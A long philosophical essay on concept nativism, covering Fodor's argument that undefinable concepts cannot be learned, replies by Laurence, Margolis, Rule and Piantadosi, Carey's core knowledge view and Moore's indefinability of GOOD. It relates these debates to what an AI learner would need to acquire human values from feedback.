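# Innate and learned concepts: which concepts cannot be learned from experience, and what a learner needs to acquire human values

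## What it means for a concept to be unlearned

Concept nativism is the view that people acquire their concepts with the help of rich, specialised mental equipment that they did not learn, and which may include some ready-made concepts. Concept empiricists hold that the senses and a few general-purpose ways of learning are enough. Philosophers have debated this since Plato, and developmental psychologists now study it through experiments on infants and young animals. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that act on human values, face a related question about what a system must already have to learn those values from people's approval and correction.

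Both debates concern how a learner generalizes from examples. Suppose a parent says "bad" when a small girl hits her brother, again when she pinches a baby, and again when she yanks the cat's tail. The next day she is standing behind someone on the stairs, a situation nobody has taught her about. To apply the lesson there, she has to group the earlier cases, and several groupings fit: acts that hurt someone, acts done with the hands, acts that lead to a loud noise, acts this parent can see. The first grouping would rule out any shove that could hurt the person, while the second would allow a shove with the hip. If she has no way of grouping the cases, she has learned only about her brother, the baby and the cat.

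Word learning works the same way. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, the developmental psychologist Carey (2011) gives the example of a child learning the made-up word "blicket". To weigh the evidence about whether it means animal, dog or dalmatian, the child must already have all three concepts. Carey therefore separates how people settle on beliefs from where they got the concepts that make up those beliefs. A good theory of how people settle on beliefs can fail to explain where the concepts came from.

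A concept is a mental representation that lets a mind think about a kind of thing, a property or a relation. Writers put the name in capitals when they mean the concept itself, so CAUSE refers to the representation in the head rather than to causes themselves. People have long disagreed about what else a representation needs to count as a concept. Some philosophers require that it combine freely with every other concept in the same mind, and others require that the thinker can reflect on it and justify using it. Carey requires only that its content go beyond what can be expressed in terms of space, time, sensation and movement, and that it play a part in the mind's central reasoning. An infant's early representation of an object might pass Carey's test but fail the other two.

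### Innate as "not learned"

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any ideas are innate. Locke held in 1690 that simple ideas come from sensation and that the mind makes all its other ideas by compounding, comparing and abstracting from them. Leibniz, like Descartes before him, thought that God had placed the foundations of mathematics in the soul. Descartes compared innate ideas to a disease that someone is born with a tendency to contract, as Gross and Rey recount in *Innateness*, so an idea could be innate even if babies do not yet think about it. Darwin later gave nativists a way to explain innate ideas through inheritance and natural selection rather than God.

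Carey uses "innate" to mean only "not learned." In her example, children need food and exercise to grow taller, so growth depends on experience, but they don't learn to grow taller. Similarly, an infant's ability to represent objects might need some visual experience to develop and still be innate. Critics had objected that infants succeed at certain object tasks only after certain experiences. Under Carey's definition, that finding doesn't show that the ability is learned unless someone also shows that the experience worked through learning.

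Whether a concept is unlearned depends on what counts as learning, a word that psychologists use for conditioning, hypothesis testing and much else. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, uses two necessary conditions: a learning process must take in inputs caused by the environment, and it must follow some rule for generalising from the information in them. The conditions are loose, but they do sort real cases. Early in a mammal's development, bursts of spontaneous activity in the retina fine-tune the wiring of a relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex. The rewiring follows a well-known learning rule, in which correlated activity changes the strength of connections. But the retina produces the activity by itself, so the process fails the input condition and the result is innate. In the *Xenopus* tadpole, the retina produces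 no such bursts and visual experience does the tuning, so the animal may well learn what is innate in mammals. Ritchie also considers "triggering", which fails the rule condition because the experience that sets off a development carries far too little information to generalise from.

Carruthers adopts the same reading of "innate" in *Innateness in Mind*. On this reading, innate traits can appear years after birth, since some traits mature at puberty without any learning. They can also change, as when people come to enjoy bitter tastes despite an innate dislike of them.

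Universality is also a poor guide to whether something is unlearned. Gross and Rey discuss the belief that one has a nose, which nearly everyone holds and would hold in almost any surroundings, but which people presumably learn by noticing their noses. Unlearned traits can also be rare. A bee larva becomes a worker or a queen depending on its food, so very few bees become queens, though no queen learned to be one. Early appearance and universality can be evidence that something is unlearned, and Carruthers uses them that way, but they are not what "unlearned" means.

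### Samuels's definition and Griffiths's complaint

The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed a rival definition in 2002, on which a mental trait is innate if it is psychologically primitive. This means that psychology can use the trait to explain other things but cannot explain how people acquire it, though neuroscience or biochemistry may be able to.

Brain damage poses a problem for this account. Carruthers mentions Capgras syndrome, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and Cotard's delusion, in which patients believe that they are dead. A lesion can produce either belief without any reasoning, so the belief has no psychological explanation, yet nobody wants to call it innate. Samuels therefore added a condition. In Margolis and Laurence's version, from *In Defense of Nativism*, a trait is innate for an organism if and only if (i) the organism does not acquire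 it by a psychological process and (ii) the organism would acquire it in the normal course of events. Lesions aren't part of the normal course of events, so the delusions don't count as innate. Neither does the command of Latin that someone would get from swallowing Fodor's imaginary "Latin pill".

The repair also has problems. Depression is fairly common in adolescence and may have a purely biochemical explanation, so it seems to be both psychologically primitive and normally acquired, yet few people would call it innate. Samuels can answer that every science relies on some notion of normal conditions, and Ritchie has some sympathy with that. But the definition also depends on where psychology ends and neuroscience begins. If only neuroscience could explain learning, everything anyone had ever learned would count as psychologically primitive, and whatever part of it people normally acquire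 would count as innate.

Brain damage is also a problem for the definition of "innate" as "not learned", since a patient with Capgras syndrome did not learn the delusion. Ritchie answers that claims about innateness belong to a particular argument, about how minds normally come to have their abilities, and that neither side of that argument has ever proposed to explain lesions or Latin pills. This answer is reasonable, but Samuels could use it too, and Ritchie more or less admits that the two definitions would then be hard to tell apart. Samuels himself described psychological primitiveness as a way of spelling out "not learned". Still, "not learned" has the advantage of not requiring us to say where one science ends and another begins.

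Griffiths (2001), a more radical critic, wants to drop the word "innate" altogether. In *What is Innateness?*, he calls the concept "irretrievably confused" and traces it to a folk theory that each animal has an inner nature that makes it the kind of animal it is. People who hold this theory expect traits that come from the inner nature to be hard to change, typical of the species and there for a purpose. Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, point out that these properties vary independently, so a trait can have any one of them without the other two. They compare innateness to the everyday idea of heat. Whether something feels hot depends on its temperature, the quantity of heat in it and how well it conducts, and physics began to make progress once people distinguished the three.

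Carruthers replies that Griffiths is talking about biological traits in general, such as opposable thumbs, whereas the old philosophical debate was always about minds, where it makes sense to contrast innate with learned. I think this reply works, but it concedes a lot to Griffiths.

Griffiths asked for new, neutral terms to replace "innate", and "unlearned" is close to one. His complaint still applies to anyone who infers from "people don't learn this" that "people can't change this" or "people are meant to be like this".

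### What every learner starts with

If innate means unlearned, then everybody believes in innate traits. Something has to explain why, as Margolis and Laurence put it, people learn about their surroundings and rocks don't, and whatever explains this cannot itself be entirely learned. They quote Quine, a skeptic of innate ideas, as saying that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms." Gopnik, in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, disputes much of Carey's theory but agrees that conceptual structure and learning are both present from the start.

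In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue that empiricists and nativists disagree about what is in the acquisition base. This base is all the psychological structures that a mind does not acquire by learning or any other psychological process, and from which it ultimately acquires all its concepts. An empiricist acquisition base contains little beyond sensory and motor representations and general learning mechanisms. A nativist one also contains abstract representations and mechanisms that specialise in one subject, such as faces or language. These are two ends of a scale, and a theorist can be near one end for number and near the other for morality.

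Put this way, nativism is compatible with any amount of learning. A nativist can agree that nobody is born with the concept ZEBRA and say that children learn it using an unlearned system for animals. When a child sees an unfamiliar creature, this system creates a new category, records what the creature looks like, and leads the child to assume that other members of the kind share a hidden nature whatever they look like. This framing also makes the dispute over what counts as a concept less pressing. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke attributes six systems of core knowledge to infants, which makes her a nativist whether or not the contents of those systems are concepts in the strict sense. Jerry Fodor is at the far end of the scale. Rule (2025) summarizes his radical nativism as the view that most if not all concepts are innate.

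The acquisition base can include things that aren't representations. Margolis and Laurence mention biases of attention, dispositions of memory and particular kinds of motivation. This matters for values because the unlearned ingredient that a learner of values needs might not be a concept.

### Value concepts, motives and inductive biases

A value concept is one that a mind uses to evaluate things, such as GOOD, HARM, FAIR or OUGHT. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* gives GOOD and BAD as potential examples of abstract concepts, which are hard to learn from experience alone because the senses do not detect what they stand for.

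A motive is a state that moves an agent to act. A motive and its matching concept can each exist without the other. A baby who spits out something bitter has a motive but needs no concept of poison. A successful con artist has to know what the victim will consider fair but has no wish to be fair. An AI system that accurately predicts people's moral verdicts has shown some grasp of the concepts people use, but its accuracy doesn't show how it will act.

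An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Margolis and Laurence use examples from animals in their defence of nativism. A rat that falls ill after drinking tends to connect the illness with the taste of what it drank and to ignore what it saw at the time. Some birds connect illness with colour instead. Vampire bats, which eat only blood, form no taste aversions, although closely related bats with mixed diets do. These animals can have much the same experience and learn different things from it, or nothing.

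The girl on the stairs could lack any of these. Without HARM, or the means to build it, she cannot form the right grouping. If she has both HARM and HAND, she needs a bias towards HARM to get from the three scoldings to the right rule. She might also work out exactly what her parent means by "bad" and not care.

### Reward, reinforcement learning and world models

Alignment researchers often describe the problem in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions pay off. The payoff is the reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and learning changes the policy so as to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

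G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r₃ = 10 adds 8.1 to the return.

Many such agents also learn a value function V(s), a forecast of the return from situation s. After each step the agent compares its old forecast with what it has just found out and corrects it by a fraction α of the difference:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next situation. Suppose the old forecast was 5, the step brought no reward, and the forecast for the next situation is 8. The error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, and with α = 0.1 the forecast rises to 5.22. "Value" in this technical sense means expected reward. It has no built-in connection with fairness or kindness.

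Some rewards are innate in people and other animals, meaning that genes fix which events produce the reward signal. For an artificial agent, engineers may write a formula for the reward, or train a second system, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output and use its predictions as the reward. In each case the agent gets a signal with no description of what earned it, so it is in roughly the same position as the girl with the word "bad".

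A world model is the part of a mind or AI system that has learned to represent and predict its surroundings. An agent can use it to work out the likely result of an action before trying it. The model also limits which explanations the agent can consider. *How to grow a self* gives the example that someone who sees a human figure can suspect it is a recording only if they have an internal model of television. If a world model contains nothing that corresponds to HARM, the agent will have to connect feedback about harmful acts to something the model does contain, such as hands or noise.

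Which concepts, if any, can no learner get from experience? And what concepts, rewards or biases must a learner already have to acquire human values from feedback? An answer to one question need not settle the other. A learner might be able to build every value concept from experience and still need an unlearned motive to care about any of them. Or the motives might be easy to supply, but the concepts might be impossible to learn for a learner that didn't start with them.

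## Fodor's argument that undefinable concepts cannot be learned

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody can learn a concept that has no definition, and that hardly any concept has one. On his view, people do not learn RED, OBJECT or even CARBURETOR. Few people accept this conclusion, but many accept the reasoning. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis 2002) quotes the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who endorsed the logic of Fodor's argument "unconditionally" but, unlike Fodor, thought that the concepts behind single words have internal structure.

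Fodor started from a standard laboratory task. An experimenter shows someone a series of cards, asks whether each one is "flurg", and says only whether the answer was right. The subject guesses that "flurg" means circular, finds out that a red circle is not flurg, and eventually settles on green. Psychologists called this concept learning. Fodor pointed out that the subject learned only that "flurg" means green, because she already needed the concept GREEN to make that guess and to notice which cards supported it.

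Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept C is to form and confirm a hypothesis about which things are Cs.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. If C consists of simpler concepts, she can state the hypothesis in those. If C is primitive, she can state it only by using C itself.
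4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Philosophers and linguists have failed to define nearly all the concepts that single words express, which suggests that these concepts are primitive.
6. So people do not learn most of the concepts that single words express.

Fodor argued that learning must be hypothesis testing because it is a rational process. Someone could in principle acquire a concept from brain surgery or a blow to the head, but nobody would call that learning. When people learn, their experience gives them evidence, and Fodor thought that evidence could only be for or against a hypothesis.

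### A learner who weighs "small or red"

Statistical models of learning show what he had in mind. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use the example of a made-up word, "dax", that means "small or red". Suppose a learner has the concepts SMALL, RED and OR and is considering three meanings for the word. She prefers simple meanings, so she starts by giving SMALL and RED a probability of 0.4 each and SMALL OR RED a probability of 0.2. She also assumes that speakers use the word correctly nine times out of ten. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise the probability of a hypothesis h when she gets new data d:

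P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over all the hypotheses h′]

First, somebody calls a small blue thing a dax. This fits both SMALL and SMALL OR RED, so each gets a likelihood of 0.9, while RED gets 0.1. The new probability of SMALL OR RED is 0.18 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Then somebody calls a large red thing a dax, which counts heavily against SMALL.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the small blue dax | After the large red dax |
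|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| RED | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| SMALL OR RED | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The learner now favours the right answer, but the evidence has only moved probability among the same three hypotheses in the table. Suppose that "dax" meant "fragile" and that she had no concept FRAGILE and no way to build one. A hypothesis missing from the table effectively has a prior probability of 0, which stays 0 whatever likelihood it is multiplied by. She could see a thousand fragile daxes and would still end up with whichever of her three hypotheses fitted best. Rule and Piantadosi add that Fodor's point also covers neural networks. Training changes a network's weights, but the network's structure fixes in advance which combinations of weights are possible.

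A learner who can combine concepts may still get a long way. In a model of word learning by Siskind, which Rule and Piantadosi describe, the learner starts with a few primitives such as CAUSE, GO and UP, and can build

LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

In words, x lifts y when x causes y to go up. A child who has the concepts CAUSE, GO and UP can state this hypothesis before she has ever thought about lifting, and evidence can then lead her to adopt it. The compositional closure of her primitives is everything she could build in this way, including LIFT. If she lacked CAUSE, she could not build it from GO and UP, so she could not build LIFT either.

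### Why Fodor thought that definitions are rare

If most words worked like "lift", as the traditional view held, a small innate stock of concepts would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the standard example of BACHELOR, which supposedly consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and notes that under this theory concepts such as GOODNESS and JUSTICE should have similar definitions.

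Fodor thought that the definitions did not exist. Laurence and Margolis go through his attempt to define the verb "paint". The first proposal is that x paints y if x covers y with paint, but a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders with paint does not paint them. Adding that x must be an agent is not enough, because someone who accidentally kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their shoes has not painted them. Adding that the agent must act intentionally also fails, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Even if covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, the definition is wrong about Michelangelo dipping his brush, since he mainly intended to cover its tip with paint but was not painting the brush. Defining LIFT as "cause to go up" fails in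 the same way, since someone who lets go of a helium balloon causes it to go up without lifting it.

These examples are less decisive than they look. Laurence and Margolis suggest that "Michelangelo painted his brush" may be true and merely odd to say. Still, most proposed definitions fail.

Many psychologists think that a concept is a prototype rather than a definition, meaning a summary of the features that its instances tend to have. Fodor objected that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish. Anyone can also think about a grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, even though there is no typical grandmother of this kind.

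If words lack both kinds of structure, a person must have at least as many innate concepts as words, and Laurence and Margolis put an ordinary adult's vocabulary at 60,000 words or more. The innate concepts would also have to cover every other word the person could have learned, including words for things nobody has invented yet.

### The versions of 1975, 1981 and 2008

Fodor changed his mind about how much the argument proves. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he mainly argued that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already think in. He left it unclear whether building LIFT out of its parts would count as learning a concept. Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts* says Fodor "flirted" at this stage with using definitions to avoid extreme nativism.

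By 1981 Fodor had decided that there were too few definitions for that. He now accepted that people could learn complex concepts. A mind might hold a new combination as a hypothesis, unavailable for reasoning or memory, until the evidence supported it. But he held that experience could only trigger primitive concepts, not provide evidence for them. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) quotes his description of triggering as "opening one's eyes and looking". This version of his argument led to the notorious claim about CARBURETOR, though Fodor ended his paper by admitting, "I am not convinced myself."

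In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor dropped the premise about definitions and concluded that nobody can learn any concept. He had already presented this version at a symposium, published in transcript as the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). Even if BACHELOR means UNMARRIED MAN, he argued, someone learning it has to consider the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. But anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept, so they cannot be learning it.

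Fodor also denied in 2008 that unlearned concepts must be innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype of a doorknob, for example, and that their brains then produce the concept by some process that psychology cannot explain. He used "innate" to mean acquired independently of experience. Carey uses it to mean only "not learned", so a concept produced this way would still be innate by her definition.

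Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, identify a dilemma for the 2008 version. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, they must already have the stereotype to state the hypothesis, which is the same circle that Fodor found in concept learning. If they learn stereotypes some other way, then not all learning is hypothesis testing, and people might learn concepts that way too.

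Margolis and Laurence also give a counterexample. A dancer who missed a class watches the others perform Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She corrects her idea of the sequence several times until only one move is missing. Then she spots it, knows she has the answer, and puts the whole sequence together. She had all the evidence before she had the complete concept, so she never had to use the concept to learn it.

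Cain is not convinced, because he thinks the dancer had the concept as soon as she had both pieces, and perhaps before she started watching, since she already had concepts for all the moves and knew how to combine them. In his view, someone who knows about anger and aardvarks does not gain a concept the first time they think of an angry aardvark, just as nobody learns more English by hearing a new sentence about hedgehogs and fleas. This is plausible for aardvarks, but it implies that people already have every concept they could ever build. Carey, whom Rule and Piantadosi quote, calls this sense of having a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because even an extreme opponent of nativism could agree that everyone has all their concepts at birth in that sense. The 1981 version, which allows people to learn complex concepts, is the more interesting claim.

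### The definability test and the concept GOOD

The 1981 version also provides a test, which is whether the learner can define the concept using concepts she already has. If she can, she can state the right hypothesis and look for evidence; otherwise, she cannot acquire the concept by testing hypotheses. The result depends on the learner as well as the concept. LIFT passes for a child who has CAUSE, GO and UP, but not for a child who lacks one of them.

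The best-known argument that GOOD cannot be defined is much older than Fodor's argument. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) held that good is simple and indefinable. In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he compares it to yellow, which nobody can explain to a person who does not already know what it is. We can define a horse by listing its many parts and qualities, but good has no parts to list.

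Moore supported this with what is now called the open question argument. Whatever definition of good someone offers, he writes in *Principia Ethica* (Standard Ebooks edition), "it may be always asked, with significance," whether the thing so defined is good. If good is defined as "pleasant", for example, people can still sensibly wonder whether everything pleasant is good, whereas nobody who understands the words wonders whether unmarried men are bachelors. Moore thought that anyone who rejected his view had to hold either that good is a complex whole, whose correct analysis people could argue about, or that the word means nothing and ethics has no subject matter.

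According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore thought that nobody can analyse goodness in non-moral terms. If he was right, and if Fodor was right about learning, then a learner who starts with only non-moral concepts can never acquire GOOD by testing hypotheses. This is an inference from the two together, since Moore was not writing about how children learn and Fodor's examples were mostly things like doorknobs. A child who hears "bad" when she hits her brother could work out that adults say it about acts that hurt people, provided she has the concept HURT. She would then know something about when adults use the word, but she would still lack the concept BAD.

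One objection to Moore's argument is that a true identity can leave an open question. People could sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is, so goodness might also be a natural property that nobody has identified yet. This objection counts mainly against Moore's claim about the property of goodness, which he did not distinguish from the concept. Someone can have the concept WATER without the concept H2O, even though both refer to the same stuff. Similarly, GOOD could be a primitive concept whatever goodness turns out to be, and it is the concept that a learner has to acquire.

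Moore's comparison with yellow raises more doubt about the inference. Nobody can define YELLOW for a blind person, but sighted people seem to learn the concept by looking at yellow things. So a concept can be indefinable and still come from experience. If GOOD is harder to acquire than YELLOW, the reason must be something other than indefinability. It may be that good acts do not look alike, which is what the perceptual test is about.

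GOOD fails the test, as do PAINT, DOG and CARBURETOR. If people somehow learn those three concepts without definitions, failing the test is no reason to think they can't learn GOOD.

### How someone could learn an undefinable concept

Hilary Putnam dismissed Fodor's conclusion, arguing that evolution could not have foreseen carburetors. Laurence and Margolis reply that this shows that something is wrong with Fodor's argument, but not what. Similarly, Zeno's paradoxes don't convince anyone that they can't cross a room, but it is still worth finding the mistake in them.

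Other critics attacked the premise that learning is hypothesis testing. People learn to swing a golf club, or to avoid a food after one bad meal, apparently without testing any hypothesis. At the 2005 symposium of the Cognitive Science Society, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that newborns could not test hypotheses because they have no concepts with which to state them. She proposed that babies redescribe what they see in terms of about sixteen innate spatial notions, such as path, contact and container. They might get a first concept of ANIMAL by noticing things that start moving by themselves, move rhythmically and respond to other things from a distance.

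In Mandler's account, babies still build their concepts out of innate parts. Laurence and Margolis point out that Fodor can restate his argument without mentioning hypotheses: a learner either constructs a concept from primitives or has it innately, and most concepts expressed by single words have no structure, so most are innate. Answering this argument requires explaining how a mind could acquire a new primitive concept without assembling it from others.

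Laurence and Margolis first ask what makes a mental representation a representation of dogs, and then how a child could come to have one. They answer the first question with Fodor's own theory. A representation means *dog* if dogs reliably cause it and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. A cat on a dark night may make someone think DOG, but only because dogs cause that thought, and dogs would still cause it even if cats never did. On this theory, the thinker needs only something in the mind that maintains the link between dogs and the representation, not a definition. Laurence and Margolis call this a sustaining mechanism.

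A child could build a concept of dogs as she does of zebras, by creating a new mental symbol, storing the animal's typical features and assuming that it has a hidden essence. She applies the symbol to other dogs because they share the stored features, above all the shape. If a "dog" turns out to be a toy, she withdraws the symbol because the toy lacks the essence she assumes dogs have. Together, the stored features and the assumption make the symbol track dogs. If she had met lions instead, the same process would have given her the concept LION.

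Experiments give this account some support. Soja, Carey and Spelke showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a T-shaped piece of brass pipe and called it a "blicket". Asked to find another blicket, the children preferred a T-shape in a different material to bits of the original material. In a similar task by Landau and colleagues, three-year-olds extended a new word to objects of the same shape 95% of the time, though they also accepted objects of a different shape 60% of the time. Gelman and Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, or without its fur. The children said more often that it would stop being a dog if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur. But all these children were old enough to have learned many words, so the results do not show that the biases are unlearned.

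Fodor objected that this process would not be learning, because someone can learn a theory and thereby acquire a concept without learning the concept. The ancient Greeks who believed that stars were holes in the heavens could still think about stars, but only by luck, since their theory was false. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few lucky cases do not show that every case is lucky. A child who stores accurate information about zebras, using a mental mechanism whose function is to store such information, acquires the concept ZEBRA because of what she has seen. They admit that they cannot define learning, but reply that Fodor should not demand a definition, since he argued that many concepts cannot be defined.

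Cain agrees that someone could learn a primitive concept like this, but doubts that children reliably do. His examples are WATER and MILK. Something is water because of its chemical structure. But if intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals synthesised a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk, Cain says it would not be milk, because being milk depends on where the liquid comes from and what it is for. A child who vaguely assumes that each liquid has an essence does not know which kind of essence to look for. She hears that animals need water and that young animals need milk, but she has no evidence that the role in animal life is essential to milk and not to water. She could easily end up with a different concept from the one her parents have.

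This is a good objection to the claim that a general belief in essences is enough, but it is less clear that it shows children's concepts are unlearned. Adults might disagree about the reptiles' liquid too, in which case their supposedly shared concept MILK may be less definite than Cain assumes. Cain also says the child lacks something like the concept MICROPHYSICAL STRUCTURE, which is not the concept WATER. So even if he is right, children need a richer starting point than Laurence and Margolis describe, but they do not need to start with WATER.

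The account is harder to apply to GOOD, because its explanation of how we learn DOG relies on dogs' shape, movement and sound. Laurence and Margolis discuss an alternative from the philosopher Ned Block, who says he learned "force", "mass" and "energy" together in his first physics course. He learned how to use these terms with one another and with some old ones, without getting definitions in words he already knew. A child might similarly learn GOOD, BAD and OUGHT as a group, by learning that people ought to avoid what is bad, though Block does not make this claim. Laurence and Margolis think Block's account is incomplete because it does not explain how the terms come to refer to anything. For moral terms, a complete account would also have to explain why GOOD applies to kindness and not to cruelty.

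### Rule and Piantadosi's three objections

Rule and Piantadosi treat concepts as computations. They first object to Fodor's assumption that acquiring a new primitive concept would let a mind express something it could not express before. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Such systems can be very simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells with eight rules that determine each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If human minds are Turing-universal, as Rule and Piantadosi argue, they can already express every computation and so every concept. Learning must then consist of something other than gaining expressive power.

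Real minds have limits, and learning can extend what they can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't directly form a concept that takes six. But it can combine three of the symbols and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then form the six-part concept by combining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. Fodor conceded something similar in 1975, but he thought the interesting question was about minds without such limits.

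Their second objection is that an undefinable concept can still have structure. They agree that attempts to define words have mostly failed. But a concept may have parts that are not themselves concepts, just as a letter in a computer's memory is made of bits, which are not letters. PAINT may be hard to define in English because its parts are computations for which English has no words. In that case, a child could learn PAINT by putting those parts together.

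This shows that Fodor overlooked a possibility, but not yet that children's minds work this way. A universal system can imitate any computation, so any concept can be described as a pattern of simple parts, but children may not learn concepts by searching through such patterns. Rule and Piantadosi say that what the mind's real primitives are remains an open empirical question. They also concede that this objection to Fodor does not apply to the 2008 version of his argument, which makes no assumption about structure.

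Their third objection does bear on that version. Fodor assumed that a person either has a concept or lacks it, and they propose to measure possession by degrees:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information, in bits, that it takes to specify the concept c. R(c) is how much of this information the learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can produce the book, but only if someone types all of it, so R is about 587,000 and possession is close to zero. A program with a button that prints the whole book possesses nearly all of it. A program with nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, needs only the right order. There are 19! possible orders, and log₂ 19! is about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's 4,850 sentences,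 the user has to supply log₂ 4,850!, or about 52,400 bits, which leaves the program with 91% of the book. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they seem to have used the natural logarithm here, which does not give an answer in bits.)

On this measure, the learner in the "dax" example does learn a concept. Picking out a hypothesis with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For SMALL OR RED, this falls from 2.3 bits at the start to 0.5 bits after two observations, so she possesses the concept to a greater degree. Fodor would call this a change in her beliefs about a concept she already had. Rule and Piantadosi reply that there is no sharp distinction between changing beliefs about a concept and learning one.

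Rule and Piantadosi's measure describes the difference between a keyboard and a button better than Fodor's yes-or-no question does, but it is also compatible with his argument. They say that R is infinite if a system's closure does not contain a concept. For example, the indigo bunting, a songbird, learns to navigate by the stars, but no amount of information would get its navigation system to form CARBURETOR. For the learner with three hypotheses, R is also infinite for FRAGILE, because FRAGILE has probability 0 and −log₂ 0 is infinite. Rule and Piantadosi avoid Fodor's conclusion about people because they think the human closure contains everything.

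### What a failed test still shows

Fodor was right about learners that have a fixed set of concepts and acquire new ones only by combining those. Such a learner cannot acquire a concept that fails the definability test, however much evidence it gets. People may not be learners of this kind. They may be able to create a new symbol and link it to something in the world, or to build concepts out of parts that are not concepts. The philosopher Kim Sterelny takes a similar middle position in *Fodor's nativism*. He agrees that people mostly do not acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but holds that they process the relevant experience in ways that go well beyond triggering.

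If nobody can define GOOD, then a learner who starts without it needs more than evidence and a stock of non-moral concepts to combine, but it doesn't follow that GOOD is innate. Laurence and Margolis say that a learner of DOG also needs a tendency to notice shape and a belief in hidden essences. Good acts have no shape in common, so anyone who thinks that people learn GOOD has to say what else a learner needs in that case. Rule and Piantadosi would answer that GOOD is among the computations that a human mind can reach. But the learner still has to find it there, and how much experience that takes depends on what she started with.

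## The core knowledge view: abstract concepts that experience cannot supply

Many developmental psychologists hold that infants start with some abstract concepts, because nothing they see, hear or feel could supply them. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey thinks Locke's plan of building every concept out of sensations was bound to fail, because nobody can express the meanings of ordinary words like "cause", "good", "seven", "gold" or "dog" in terms of perceptual features such as colour and shape.

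Her claim suggests adding a perceptual test to the definability test. A concept passes if its instances share an appearance that a learner could use to pick them out. SEVEN fails, because seven shoes and seven knocks on a door have no look or sound in common. CAUSE fails for the same reason, since a push that topples a glass doesn't look or sound like a rumour that starts a bank run. DOG passes, because dogs look alike enough for a toddler to recognise most of them. Carey can still be right about the meaning of "dog", since a shaved dog is a dog and a toy dog isn't, but a learner of DOG can use appearance as evidence.

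| Concept | Can a learner define it in simpler concepts? | Do its instances share an appearance? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | No | Yes |
| BACHELOR | Yes, as UNMARRIED MAN | No |
| CAUSE | No accepted definition | No |
| BELIEF | No accepted definition | No |

Sighted people can acquire the concept RED by looking at red things, and BACHELOR by combining two concepts they already have. Neither method works for CAUSE or BELIEF. A mind that has these concepts must have either started with some of their content or acquired it in a third way. Ruling out the first two methods therefore suggests that a concept may have unlearned content, but doesn't prove that it does.

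The concept CAUSE may have some basis in what babies see. When one shape glides up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off, adults see the first shape launch the second, and these launches look alike. Jean Mandler thinks that babies build their concepts from a few spatial notions. On her account, they would get something like MAKE MOVE from such events. Carey accepts that a baby could store what launches have in common, perhaps as a sort of mental film, but she asks what would make the film represent causing and not just one movement followed by another.

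The psychologist Alan Leslie made a similar argument about BELIEF and other concepts of mental states. He argued that a child could not learn to attend to mental states that it had no means of representing. Suppose a boy watches his father search a coat pocket for keys that are on the table. If the boy has the concept BELIEF, he can notice that his father thinks the keys are in the pocket. If he doesn't, he sees only a hand go into a pocket and come out empty, however many searches he watches. The most plausible reply is that children invent BELIEF as a hidden cause of what people do, much as scientists posit things they cannot see. Carey grants that a learner who looks for hidden causes might create new concepts this way. She says it would be very interesting if someone showed that BELIEF arises like this, but she thinks it unlikely.

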